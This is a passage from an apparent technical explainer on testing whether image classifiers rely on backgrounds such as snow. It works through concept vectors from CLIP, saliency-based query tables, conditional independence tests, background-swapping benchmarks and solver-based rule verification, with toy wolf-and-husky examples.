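Most of these templates suit objects better than backgrounds. For settings such as "in a tree", Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues used "a photo of an object in a tree", or replaced "an object" with each class name and averaged the results. Averaging the results for "a photo of a wolf in the snow", "a photo of a husky in the snow" and so on should keep any one animal from dominating the snow vector.

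The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine similarity between the concept vector v and the image's embedding c(x):

cos(c(x), v) = c(x) · v / ( ‖c(x)‖ ‖v‖ )

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, an image at (3, 4) would have strength 0.6 for a snow vector (1, 0) and 0.8 for a grass vector (0, 1).

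A query needs something true or false, so Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues converted the strengths using thresholds. To find pictures with skis but no snow and no people, they looked for images whose similarity to "skis" was high and whose similarities to "snow" and "human" were low, where "high" could mean three standard deviations above the average. They kept "and" and "not" out of the captions because CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation.

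Mangal and colleagues instead compare two concepts, as in their truck rule about wheels and ears. This avoids choosing a threshold, but "snow is stronger than grass" can be true of a photo of a kitchen, where both are weak. They also define an image as containing a concept if that concept is stronger in the image than every other concept on a list. The result depends on the list, which they usually restrict to concepts irrelevant to the image.

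So far the embedding has come from CLIP, whereas the query is about some other classifier with its own embedding e(x). The last step is to learn an affine map, which multiplies the classifier's embedding by a matrix M and adds a fixed vector d. Training chooses M and d to make the average of

‖ M e(x) + d − c(x) ‖²

as small as possible over a set of images. The strength of snow for the classifier is then the cosine similarity between M e(x) + d and the snow vector. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues allowed only affine maps because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the embedding considerably. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map. Because the map is so simple, a solver can handle it together with the classifier's head and leave out CLIP's large image encoder.

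Mangal and colleagues fitted such a map from ResNet18, a classifier with 96.73% accuracy on RIVAL10, to CLIP. On test images, the mean squared error was 0.963 and R² was 0.786. The error is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the scale of the embeddings. R² is the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the map predicts, so about a fifth is left unpredicted.

They also show photographs that ResNet18 and CLIP label differently. ResNet18 labels one photograph of a plane "ship", while CLIP correctly labels it "plane". When they applied the map to ResNet18's embedding and then used CLIP's method of choosing a label, the result was "ship". In another case, ResNet18 labels a ship "frog", CLIP labels it "ship", and the mapped embedding gives "frog".

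Mangal and colleagues present these cases as evidence that the alignment is imperfect. However, the mapped embedding agrees with ResNet18 both times, which is arguably desirable when studying ResNet18's mistakes. Snow(x) now has two possible meanings. It could mean that the photograph contains snow, or that the classifier's embedding contains signs of snow. The second can be false for a photograph of a blizzard if the classifier discards all information about the background, so a query should specify which meaning it uses.

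### Checking that the concepts mean what their names say

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues compared the strengths with RIVAL10's human labels, using a ResNet-50 mapped to CLIP. They report an AUROC of 0.8, meaning a randomly chosen image with an attribute scores higher than one without it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mangal and colleagues' method doesn't require attribute labels on the test images. They called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. For trucks, the relevant attributes are wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text, which leaves 12 irrelevant ones. Each pair of a relevant and an irrelevant attribute gives an expected ordering, such as "wheels stronger than wings", so trucks have 72 orderings and all classes together have 522. They measured how often each ordering held on test images of the class.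 The rates for trucks were consistently high except for orderings involving "text", both with CLIP's own embeddings and with the mapped ones. If experts supply the orderings, the test images need only class labels.

This test can expose a useless concept vector, but it can't show that the "wheels" vector represents wheels. Most trucks stand on roads, so a vector that responded to asphalt would also be stronger than "wings" on most pictures of trucks, and would pass. A stricter test would use pictures that show the object without its usual background, such as a truck in a field, and the background without the object, such as an empty road. The case study also didn't validate any background concept, because its 18 concepts are RIVAL10's attributes.

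### When a concept contains its usual background

The same problem could affect "wolf muzzle". Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first being 1 for a long muzzle and the second 1 for snow. Of 100 long-muzzled animals, 95 stand in snow, and of 100 short-muzzled ones, 5 do. A common way to get a concept vector from example pictures is to subtract the average embedding without the concept from the average embedding with it. Here this gives

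(1, 0.95) − (0, 0.05) = (1, 0.9)

so the "long muzzle" vector is almost as much about snow as about muzzles. A long-muzzled animal on grass has strength 0.74, and a short-muzzled animal in snow has 0.67. A classifier that responded only to snow could then satisfy a rule such as "if the label is 'wolf', a long muzzle is strongly present", and the rule would appear to show that it looks at the animal.

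Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained concept vectors to mark where an object is in a picture, using seven networks and two datasets with 20 and 50 concepts. Then they cut the objects out, pasted them onto other backgrounds and measured how well the marked area overlapped the object. The table gives some results for vectors trained on one picture at a time and then averaged. Each figure is the percentage change in overlap compared with arbitrary backgrounds.

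| Concept | Snow | Road | Indoors | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red fox | +8.9 | −2.4 | −12.7 | −15.8 |
| wild boar | +0.6 | +0.1 | −8.3 | −11.1 |
| kuvasz (a white dog) | −5.1 | +0.5 | −4.4 | −5.2 |
| container ship | +13.9 | −1.3 | −14.8 | −24.9 |

The background matters, and snow helps with some concepts and hurts with others. Schwalbe and colleagues emphasise the danger of failing to detect animals on roads, but the changes for animals on roads are much smaller than those indoors. A drop in overlap also doesn't prove that the vector contains the old background, since a cluttered background such as machinery may make any object harder to outline.

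Their second experiment is better evidence. They trained new concept vectors on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The new vectors pointed in noticeably different directions from the originals and did better on unfamiliar backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. So the backgrounds of the example pictures had affected the original vectors. One new background per picture was enough, so the remedy takes little extra work. It can't remove a bias in the network's own embedding. Schwalbe and colleagues also left open whether the biases they found lead to actual failures.

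Their vectors came from example pictures, which CLIP's text encoder doesn't need. But CLIP also learned to associate objects with backgrounds from its training photographs. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's predictions over images with the same background and found that railway tracks led it to predict "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) traces such biases to CLIP's training objective, which links an object and a scene more strongly the more often they occur together. These results concern CLIP's predictions, but a concept vector from the same space probably has similar biases.

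The affine map can add the same fault even if CLIP is perfect. If the classifier's embedding records only snow, the map has to predict CLIP's muzzle value for the 200 animals above from snow alone. Its best predictions are 0.95 with snow and 0.05 without, so every husky in snow seems to have a long muzzle. R² for the muzzle value would be 0.81 even though the classifier has no information about muzzles, so a good fit on test images with the same confounding can't rule this out. It would be safer to fit the map on images where muzzles and snow vary independently. Mangal and colleagues fitted theirs on RIVAL10's training images, which were also used to train the classifier's head.

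*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate concepts without making new pictures. It found that vectors for "beard" and "necktie", trained on photographs of celebrities, point in similar directions because the two often occur together, so it added a penalty for concept vectors that aren't perpendicular. The vectors became nearly perpendicular and could still largely be used to distinguish pictures with a concept from pictures without it. But two perpendicular vectors can both be wrong, and according to the paper, too strong a penalty makes the directions essentially random.

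*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) estimates all the concept vectors together, using a regression that predicts each image's embedding from its labels for 256 concepts. The vector for "long muzzle" is the change in the predicted embedding when that label is added and the others stay the same. In the example with 200 animals, the regression would give (1, 0) for the muzzle and (0, 1) for snow, apart from a small effect of the penalty that stabilises it. On real photographs, the regression reduced the average overlap between vectors from 0.171 to 0.111. Training small networks to adjust the embeddings reduced it further, to 0.057.

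The separated vectors were worse than simple differences of averages at detecting whether a concept was present, with an AUROC of 0.868 against 0.907. Zhou and Gerych expected this, since sky is evidence of an aeroplane. Choosing a vocabulary by how accurately it detects concepts can therefore favour vectors that mix in the background.

The regression controls only for concepts on its list. If pine trees are missing from the list, "long muzzle" may still include them. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a concept vector can also depend strongly on the choice of examples without the concept. If all the pictures without snow were taken indoors, the "snow" vector might partly mean "outdoors".

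None of this helps if the confounding is complete. The labels for "long muzzle" and "snow" are then identical, so the regression gives both concepts the same vector, and separating them requires new pictures in which the labels differ.

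## What can a query over a labelled dataset show?

Once every image has a value for properties such as "snow in the background", the simplest global check is to search a table with one row per image, one column per property and a last column for the classifier's prediction. To answer the snow query, ∃x ( Snow(x) ∧ ¬Wolf(x) ), a program checks each row until it finds a snowy image that the classifier did not label "wolf" or reaches the end. The search takes little compute because the classifier runs only once per image. Nearly all of the effort goes into filling the property columns.

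### Two classifiers with the same table

The toy classifier outputs "wolf" when there is snow, or when there is a long muzzle and no collar. A labelled dataset might contain 40 wolves in snow with long muzzles and no collars, and 40 huskies on ground without snow with short muzzles and collars. The toy classifier would label all 80 correctly, and so would a second classifier that uses only the muzzle.

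| Images | Snow | Long muzzle | Collar | Toy classifier | Muzzle-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 wolves | yes | yes | no | wolf | wolf |
| 40 huskies | no | no | yes | husky | husky |
| 1 extra husky | yes | no | yes | wolf | husky |

Without the extra husky, the two classifiers produce identical tables, so every query over the table has the same answer for both. Yet the toy classifier depends on snow for six of the eight possible inputs, while the muzzle-only classifier never does. The 80 images cover only two of the eight combinations of features. Each of the other six could get either label, so 2⁶ = 64 different classifiers fit the table, including one that depends only on collars.

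The extra husky, with a short muzzle and a collar in snow, separates the two classifiers. It also proves that the toy classifier depends on snow, because the husky's row differs from the other huskies' rows only in the snow and has a different label. Even with this row, 32 of the 64 classifiers still fit the labelled data, including one that depends only on snow.

With photographs, a pair like this is weaker evidence. Two pictures whose rows differ only in the snow column also differ in lighting, pose and other properties that have no column. Two pictures with identical rows can even get different labels, which can't happen in the toy example. Researchers who work with photographs therefore mostly measure how often a property and a label occur together, rather than relying on single exceptions.

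### SEFA: a table built from saliency maps

The master's thesis *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (Soilis, 2020) presents a system for answering queries that combine several properties. Soilis argued that existing methods could not answer such queries. The examples concern a network that predicts the gender of pedestrians in surveillance pictures. They include whether the network associates the combination of a white bag and long hair with "female", and whether it associates a white bag without long hair with "male".

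In SEFA's table, unlike the one above, a property counts as present only if it lies in a part of the image that affects the network's output. The system fills the table in three steps.

1. It computes a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. The method, SmoothGrad, makes several copies of the image with random noise added, calculates for each copy how much a small change in each pixel would change the class score, and averages the results.
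2. A person draws boxes around the highlighted areas and names what each one contains, for example the element "hair" with the attributes "long" and "black".
3. A program turns these words into yes/no columns for elements, attributes, pairs such as "long hair", and combinations joined by "and". An optional "not" covers absent properties. On the gender task, it raised the number of queries from 1,265 to 3,932.

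The table is a small database built from explanations of single predictions, so it can avoid the problem of identical tables. If the maps are accurate, the muzzle-only classifier has no entries in its snow column, even for a wolf in a snowfield. Any errors in the maps will also appear in the table.

To analyse the table, Soilis mainly used two statistics:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / ( N · min(r − 1, c − 1) ) )

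For each combination of a property value and a predicted label, O is the number of images observed and E is the number expected if the property and the label were unrelated. N is the number of images, r the number of labels and c the number of property values, here two. χ² tests whether the property and the label are associated, and Cramér's V measures the strength of the association from 0 to 1. If the columns recorded everything visible in the 80 wolf and husky pictures, E would be 20 in every cell, χ² would be 80, and V would be 1 for snow and also for the muzzle and the collar, whichever of the two classifiers made the predictions.

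### How many images SEFA needs

Annotating 300 images took between three and five hours. To find out how many are necessary, Soilis had 800 images annotated for each of four networks. Soilis used the results from 400 of them as a reference and measured how much of it smaller samples recovered. About 100 images were enough to recover the properties with a V of 0.4 or more. Properties between 0.2 and 0.4 needed roughly 300, and no sample size tested reliably recovered those below 0.2. Each of the four experiments covered only two or three classes, and Soilis expects tasks with many classes to need considerably more images.

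The reference is SEFA's own output on more images, so the experiment measures how stable the results are. A consistent mistake in the saliency maps would appear in both the reference and the samples, so comparing them would not reveal it.

These thresholds also favour common properties. If two labels are equally common, and a property appears in a fraction p of one label's images and in none of the other's, then V = √( p / (2 − p) ). The property has to appear in about 28% of the first label's images for V to reach 0.4, and in about 8% to reach 0.2. In the gender data, red hair appeared in 4% of the "female" pictures and in none of the "male" ones, and its V was 0.12. Soilis discarded everything at 0.2 or below, so it would also discard a background found in 4% of one class's photographs, even if that background appeared in no other class.

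Discarding weak associations does protect against chance results, though, if there are enough images. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 63 of 1,265 unrelated properties would pass by chance. With 300 images and two labels, a cut-off of V = 0.2 corresponds to a χ² of 12, which chance produces only about once in 1,900 tests. With 100 images, it corresponds to a χ² of 4, which chance produces about once in 22 tests, so the cut-off gives very little protection.

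### Planted biases

Nobody knows for certain which properties an ordinary network uses, so Soilis planted some. In one experiment, pictures of women received a date stamp and pictures of men a stamp with date and time. In another, the design was more devious:

| Stamp | Without a city name | With a city name |
|---|---|---|
| date only | female | male |
| date and time | male | female |

Here only the combination of the time and the city name reveals the label. The time alone doesn't help, since it appears on half the pictures of each gender, and neither does the city name alone. Networks trained on the altered pictures reached at least 98.98% accuracy on altered test pictures, compared with 76.25% for the network trained on the originals, so they almost certainly learned to use the stamps.

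With 200 annotated images per network, SEFA recovered the planted rules. In the second experiment, "city and hour" had a V of 0.45 and "city and not hour" 0.46. A perfect table would have given 0.58 for both, so the maps or the annotators probably missed some of the stamps. Queries without "and" would have found nothing in this case.

In the first experiment, "hour" had a V of 0.93 but "day" had only 0.24, because the maps for women's pictures often highlighted the place where the time appeared in men's pictures instead of the date. The network had apparently learned to check whether a time was present, and the property that described this best was "not hour", also with a V of 0.93. A missing object can therefore matter to a classifier as much as a present one, but a person who names only what is inside the highlighted areas will not record its absence. The "not" columns record it only if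 the object appears in other pictures.

Soilis also tested real backgrounds, using photographs of lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish. The lobsters are usually on plates, the sharks in the sea and the tench in an angler's hands. Soilis took a network trained on 1,000 classes, including these three, and retrained a copy on the three alone, expecting the copy to rely more on the backgrounds. The original network's ten strongest properties were body parts and the colour orange, while the copy's included "blue water", "water" and "green", each with a V of about 0.7.

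*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) is a peer-reviewed paper developed from the thesis. Its system, SECA, can send the saliency maps to paid online workers and groups the workers' synonyms automatically, but the authors annotated the images for the main accuracy tests. They repeated the stamp experiments and got the same result. For the retrained fish network, they also reported grass (0.58) and trees (0.47) for the tench and plates (0.35) for the lobsters.

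They write that the original network did not use these background properties. However, their results for that network include "white plate" at 0.31 and "water and shark body" at 0.60, both above the cut-off of 0.2. The retrained network probably relies more on the background, but the original seems to rely on it too. SECA also flagged a few properties that the researchers had not planted. In the experiment with city names, "coat" had a V of 0.19 because the coats were next to the stamps and the maps often highlighted both.

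Balayn and colleagues also looked for longer combinations by fitting a decision tree to the table. One branch labelled pictures "male" if they had no long hair, no ear, no background, nothing black and no road. It was right for 96% of the 25 pictures it covered, but it is hard to believe that a network recognises men this way. The table had 78 elements and only 300 rows, and the researchers conclude that the tree had fitted chance patterns in the sample. Richer query languages make such patterns more likely, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of annotated images.

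### Finding the query from the answers

In the methods described so far, a person chooses the queries or a program tries all the short ones. In *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers*, Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues instead start from the images that received a certain label and search for a query whose answers are those images. Database researchers call this query reverse engineering.

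Their images are in a knowledge base, which stores facts about individual objects and how they are related. This makes it more precise than a flat table. If a table has the columns "large", "grey" and "cube", a row with three yeses might describe a picture of a small cube next to a large grey ball. In a knowledge base, the query for a large grey cube and a large cylinder is

{ x | ∃y ∃z ( contains(x, y) ∧ Large(y) ∧ Grey(y) ∧ Cube(y) ∧ contains(x, z) ∧ Large(z) ∧ Cylinder(z) ) }

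and its answers are the images x that contain such objects y and z. Queries of this kind use only "and" and "there exists". They cannot say that something is absent, unless the absence has a name of its own.

The search starts with one query per image, which lists everything known about that image. The program then replaces two similar queries with the most specific query that covers both, removes redundant parts, and repeats. For example, merging "snow, long muzzle, pine trees" with "snow, short muzzle, pine trees" gives "snow, pine trees". Each merged query short enough to read becomes a candidate explanation. The method keeps whatever the merged images share, whether or not the classifier uses it, so "pine trees" stays in the query until it is merged with a query that lacks it.

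The program scores each candidate by comparing its answers, A, with the images that got the label, P:

- Precision is |A ∩ P| / |A|. If it is 1, the query is enough for the label on this dataset.
- Recall is |A ∩ P| / |P|. If it is 1, the query is needed for the label on this dataset.
- Degree is |A ∩ P| / |A ∪ P|. It is 1 only if the answers and the labelled images are the same.

### CLEVR-Hans3: a confounder inside the object

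Liartis and colleagues tested their method on CLEVR-Hans3, a collection that Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, created to study confounding. It consists of computer-generated pictures of simple solids, with three classes:

- Class 1 has a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training pictures, the cube is always grey.
- Class 2 has a small metal cube and a small sphere. In the training pictures, the sphere is always metal.
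- Class 3 has a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no confounding feature.

The test pictures drop the restrictions on colour and material. The confounding feature is part of the object, so it occupies the same pixels as the shape that defines the class. Stammer and colleagues chose this design because a saliency map cannot separate the two. They illustrate the problem with coloured handwritten digits, where each digit had its own colour in training. A network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 23% on test images with other colours. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the map highlighted the zero, the correct object, but did not show that the colour caused the mistake. Snow is easier to separate from a wolf because the two are in different parts of the picture.

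Liartis and colleagues trained a network that was right on 99.4% of the validation pictures, which have the same confounding as the training pictures. Of the 750 test pictures in class 1, it recognised only 118, assigning 511 to class 2 and 121 to class 3. It also put seven pictures from other classes in class 1, so 125 pictures got that label. The best query for the label described pictures with a large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object. The researchers then removed parts of the query to see which ones mattered.

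| The picture contains | Labelled class 1 | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| large grey cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 0 |
| large cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 108 | 547 |
| large grey cube, large cylinder | 93 | 0 |

The requirement for a metal object turned out to be incidental, and the query does better without it, but the colour grey is essential. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 572 pictures that have the right shapes and a large metal object but no large grey cube. The network labelled only 25 of them (4%) "class 1", compared with all 83 of the pictures that do have a large grey cube. Both groups satisfy the true rule for class 1, so the class definition can't explain the difference.

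Two further mistakes fit the same explanation. The network labelled 748 of the 750 pictures in class 3 correctly. It assigned the other two to class 1, and both contained a large grey cube.

Grey is only part of the explanation. The query for a large grey cube and a large cylinder covers 93 of the 125 pictures with the label, so the other 32 must have got it in some other way. The results for class 2 are harder to interpret. The most precise query names five different objects and covers only 116 of 1,247 pictures, which looks like a coincidence in the data. Liartis and colleagues conclude that the metal sphere had a much smaller effect than the grey cube.

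The facts in this knowledge base were complete and correct because the program that drew the pictures also recorded what was in them. Property labels for photographs are rarely as reliable.

### Holding the true class fixed

The comparison between grey cubes and other cubes is informative because all the pictures satisfy the same class rule. Without such a restriction, an association between a property and a prediction may only reflect the fact that the property goes with the class. Reimers and colleagues proposed a test that deals with this directly. They check whether the prediction still varies with the feature once the true class is held fixed:

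P( prediction | feature, true class ) ≠ P( prediction | true class )

Suppose a dataset contains 100 wolves, 95 of them in snow, and 100 huskies, 5 of them in snow. All the wolves have long muzzles and all the huskies have short ones. The table gives the share of each group that two simple classifiers label "wolf".

| Classifier | Wolves in snow | Wolves without snow | Huskies in snow | Huskies without snow |
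|---|---|---|---|---|
| looks only at the muzzle | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| looks only at snow | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Over all 200 animals, Cramér's V between snow and the prediction is 0.9 for the muzzle-only classifier and 1 for the snow-only classifier. Someone who saw only the 0.9 would probably conclude that the muzzle-only classifier relies on snow. But within each true class, its predictions don't vary with the snow at all, while the snow-only classifier's predictions depend entirely on it.

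The χ² test in SEFA and SECA doesn't hold the true class fixed, so high values for "water" don't by themselves prove that a network uses water to recognise sharks. The saliency map protects against this mistake, because it should leave out the water if the network doesn't use it.

The conditional test requires images of the same class both with and without the feature. In the table of 40 wolves and 40 huskies, snow never varies within a class, so there is nothing to compare. With 95 wolves in snow and 5 without, a comparison is possible, but one of the two groups has only five images.

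A similar problem arises when the classifier labels every image correctly. The predicted label then never varies within a class, so the test finds no dependence on anything. The test can still be informative if it uses the classifier's score instead of its label, because a wolf with no snow in the background may get a lower score for "wolf" even when the label stays the same.

A classifier that ignores the background can also produce a positive result. Suppose 20 of 100 huskies are in snow, and half of those 20 come from a long-muzzled line of sled dogs, compared with 8 of the 80 others. The muzzle-only classifier then labels 50% of the snowy huskies "wolf" and 10% of the rest. Its prediction depends on snow within the class "husky", but only because the huskies in snow are more likely to have long muzzles. Holding muzzle length fixed as well would remove the effect, but this is possible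 only if the dataset records it. The test therefore shows that the true class cannot explain the association, but not that the classifier uses the feature.

A negative result applies only to the images in the dataset. If every animal in a dataset had a long muzzle and no collar, the toy classifier would label all of them "wolf" with or without snow, and the test would find no reliance on the background. Adding one husky with a collar could change the result.

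### Swapping backgrounds across a dataset

To avoid these difficulties, a tester can create the missing combinations of animal and background. In its simplest form, which Liao and Chen, in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, use, background swapping combines two images pixel by pixel:

y = m · x + (1 − m) · b

Here x is the original photograph, b is a new background, and the mask m is 1 for pixels on the object and 0 elsewhere. If the tester gives every animal the same set of backgrounds, the background can no longer correlate with muzzle length, breed or any other trait of the animal.

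In the opening example, swapping also distinguishes three classifiers that had the same table before the swap. When the snow is moved from behind the 40 wolves to behind the 40 huskies, the muzzle-only classifier keeps all its labels. The toy classifier still labels the wolves "wolf" because of their muzzles, but now labels the huskies "wolf" too, so 40 of the 80 labels change. A classifier that uses only the snow changes all 80.

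The best-known test of this kind is the Backgrounds Challenge, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2020. It uses nine classes from ImageNet and pastes objects onto backgrounds taken from other images. Its accuracy gap is the accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class minus the accuracy on backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. A classifier that scored 90% on the first and 75% on the second would have a gap of 15 points. Pasting leaves visible seams, which can lower accuracy whatever the background, but both sets of images have them, so this effect should largely cancel out in the gap.

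An average over backgrounds does not distinguish a network that does slightly worse on every new background from one that fails on a few particular ones. Liao and Chen trained four networks on the same nine classes. The networks had equal accuracy and equal worst-case accuracy but reacted differently to different backgrounds. For a wolf detector in the Alps, failing on snow matters far more than failing on kitchens.

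The tester chooses backgrounds by how closely they relate to the original scene. A program lists what it recognises in the picture, such as sky and trees, and looks up what else tends to appear with those things in a large collection. From "sky" and "tree" it finds "field road", "botanic garden" and "water", and further steps lead to less related scenes. The tester can then plot the network's response against each background's distance from the original scene.

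Liao and Chen pasted in existing photographs because image-generating models sometimes added unrequested objects. The model they tried put a fish in a sea background. "Fish" was one of the nine classes, so a classifier that answered "fish" would have been right about part of the picture.

### Does lower accuracy mean reliance on the background?

*Concept Regions Matter*, a study of CLIP and related models, argues that accuracy is a poor measure of background reliance, even when the backgrounds vary systematically. A model can give the right label because of the background, as when CLIP recognises a water ouzel, a river bird, by the water around it. It can also give the wrong label while responding to the animal, as when it mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah.

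To separate these cases, the researchers group the patches of an image by similarity, block one group at a time inside the model, and record how much the match between the image and the predicted label drops. An error counts as background-driven if the most important groups lie mainly outside the object. They first applied this method to CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs with an "easy" set and a "hard" set that is meant to have unusual backgrounds. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of errors that were background-driven was almost the same, at 6.23% for the easy set and 7.26% for the hard set.

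Background-driven errors rise from 2.0% to 3.4% of all pictures. By this measure, the background accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference between the two sets. Confusion between similar species causes many more errors.

The researchers then made their own collection, COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, which gave 33,000 pictures. Further versions change the object's size, the viewpoint and other factors. Some of the results support their argument well:

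| Model | Change to the pictures | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | new background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | new background, object resized | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| DataComp model, 16-pixel patches | new background | 55.7% | 14.2% |
| DataComp model, 32-pixel patches | new background | 55.8% | 23.6% |

The first two rows show the same model with objects of different sizes. Its accuracy is nearly the same in both, but the background-driven share doubles. The models in the last two rows were trained on the same dataset and are almost equally accurate, but the one that divides images into larger patches makes many more background-driven errors.

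The study's measure also has a problem. When only the backgrounds changed, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points. But background-driven errors made up 15.6% of its errors on those pictures, or about 7.5% of all the pictures, so something else must explain most of the fall. The editing model may have altered the objects or added new ones, as Liao and Chen worried such models might.

The measure may also miss part of the background's influence. Suppose CLIP recognises a chimpanzee partly by the forest behind it. When the same chimpanzee appears in a living room, CLIP may label it a siamang, a similar ape, based on the face alone. The measure would count this as an error about the object, because the face supports the wrong label. But if changing only the background changed the label, the original prediction did depend on the background.

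## How does a solver check a rule over a whole region of inputs?

A solver can check a rule over a whole region because it treats the input as a list of unknown numbers within stated bounds and looks for values that break the rule. Searching a dataset, by contrast, proves nothing about images outside it. Mangal and colleagues applied the solver method to image classifiers using Con_spec, the language in which they wrote their rule about trucks, wheels and ears.

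### Rules in Con_spec

Con_spec has two kinds of predicate. The strength predicate >(x, wheels, ears) is true if wheels are more strongly present in image x than ears. The prediction predicate predict(x, truck) is true if the classifier labels x "truck". Rules combine these with "and", "or" and "not", as in

predict(x, truck) → >(x, wheels, ears)

The affine map translates the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space, and a concept's strength is again the cosine similarity between its concept vector and the translated embedding.

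Under this definition, both the label and the strengths depend on the image only through its embedding, so two images with the same embedding satisfy the same rules. Mangal and colleagues prove that, as a result, a classifier satisfies a rule over a set of images exactly when its head satisfies the rule over their embeddings. This makes the problem much smaller, because the solver can leave out the encoder, which contains nearly all of the network's layers.

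Nobody has a formula for the set of embeddings that real photographs produce, so Mangal and colleagues approximate that set with a box, which gives each coordinate a minimum and a maximum value. A proof for the box covers every photograph whose embedding lies inside it, but a counterexample may not correspond to any photograph, because the box also contains points that no photograph produces.

### Turning a rule into inequalities

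To test the truck rule, the solver looks for an embedding w that gets the label "truck" even though ears are at least as strong as wheels. The table shows the constraints next to a much smaller example, in which the embedding has only two numbers, m for the muzzle and s for the snow. The head outputs "wolf" if m + 2s is at least 1, and "husky" otherwise. The rule is that m is at least s whenever the label is "wolf".

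| Constraint | Truck classifier | Two-number example |
|---|---|---|
| Box | lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each coordinate i | 0 ≤ m ≤ 1, 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 |
| Head | (A_truck − A_k) · w + b_truck − b_k ≥ 0 for each other class k | m + 2s ≥ 1 |
| Map to CLIP | z = Mw + d | none needed |
| Negated rule | z · q_ears > z · q_wheels | s > m |
| Slack variable | z · q_ears ≥ z · q_wheels + ε, with ε as large as possible | s ≥ m + ε, with ε as large as possible |

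The head of the truck classifier multiplies the embedding by a matrix A and adds a vector b to get one score per class. The head constraint requires "truck" to score at least as high as every other class. M and d define the affine map, and q_ears and q_wheels are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1.

Cosine similarity divides by the length of z, which is a nonlinear operation, but this divisor appears on both sides of the negated rule and cancels. The remaining constraints are all linear, so the points that satisfy them form a region with flat sides, and ε is largest at one of its corners. Standard programs solve such problems quickly, even with hundreds of unknowns.

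The slack variable ε measures how badly the rule can fail. In the two-number example, its largest value is 1, at the point (0, 1), where there is full snow and no muzzle. The head outputs "wolf" there because 0 + 2 is at least 1, so the rule is false over this box. A negative maximum would mean the rule holds with some margin.

### Results for trucks and cars

The case study on RIVAL10 used a ResNet18 whose head is a single linear layer that maps 512 numbers to ten scores. Of the 522 candidate orderings, Mangal and colleagues kept only those that held on more than 95% of the training images. This filter removes orderings that make little sense, but it would also remove a sensible ordering that the classifier often broke. Checking a rule took a few seconds at most.

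They drew the box in three ways:

- around the embeddings of all images that the classifier labels "truck";
- around those that it correctly labels "truck";
- around smaller groups of images that share a pattern of active neurons, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

The results give the size of each violation rather than a pass or fail. For trucks, the ordering "rectangular above patterned" had the smallest violation, while "wheels above coloured eyes" had a large one. This large violation means the box contains a point that the classifier labels "truck" even though coloured eyes are clearly stronger than wheels there. A photograph of a truck is unlikely to produce such an embedding.

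For both trucks and cars, every rule had a smaller violation in the box of correctly labelled images than in the box of all images with that label. Mangal and colleagues expected this, reasoning that a classifier should follow the rules more closely when it is right. But the first box lies inside the second, and shrinking a region can never increase the largest violation in it. Shrinking the box for any other reason could have had the same effect, so the result is weak evidence for their explanation.

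The boxes based on neuron patterns had even smaller violations, and different boxes satisfied different rules. Three of them, two for trucks and one for cars, satisfied every rule, but each contained only one embedding. Mangal and colleagues conclude that properties hold only in small regions.

They also tested CLIP itself as a classifier, with 37 rules for trucks and 32 for cars. Each box was centred on the average embedding of a class and extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each direction. The solver found a counterexample to every rule in every box. The largest violations were around 0.3 in the smallest boxes and about 6 in the largest. Two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2, so these figures are on another scale. Cancelling the length of z from the inequality made ε grow with that length, so a large violation may partly reflect a long embedding.

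The shape of the box probably explains many of the counterexamples. A box in 512 dimensions has 2⁵¹² corners, and most of them combine extreme values from many different photographs. The box can also miss ordinary photographs. If its ranges came from 2,000 images, a new image of the same kind would have about 1 chance in 1,000 of falling outside the range for any one coordinate. Over 512 coordinates, the chance of falling outside at least one range could be as high as a half, and the proof would not cover such an image.

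A further problem is that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate parts of its space. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of map, notes this and therefore subtracts the average from the image embeddings and the concept vectors. Without this step, one concept vector may be closer to images in general than another. An ordering such as "wheels above ears" would then depend partly on the two captions, whatever the picture showed.

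### A true rule about a classifier that uses snow

Suppose the box in the two-number example shrinks so that m ranges from 0.6 to 1 and s from 0 to 0.5. Now m is always greater than s, so the rule "if the label is 'wolf', m is at least s" holds throughout the box. The largest value of ε is −0.1, at the point (0.6, 0.5), so m exceeds s by at least 0.1.

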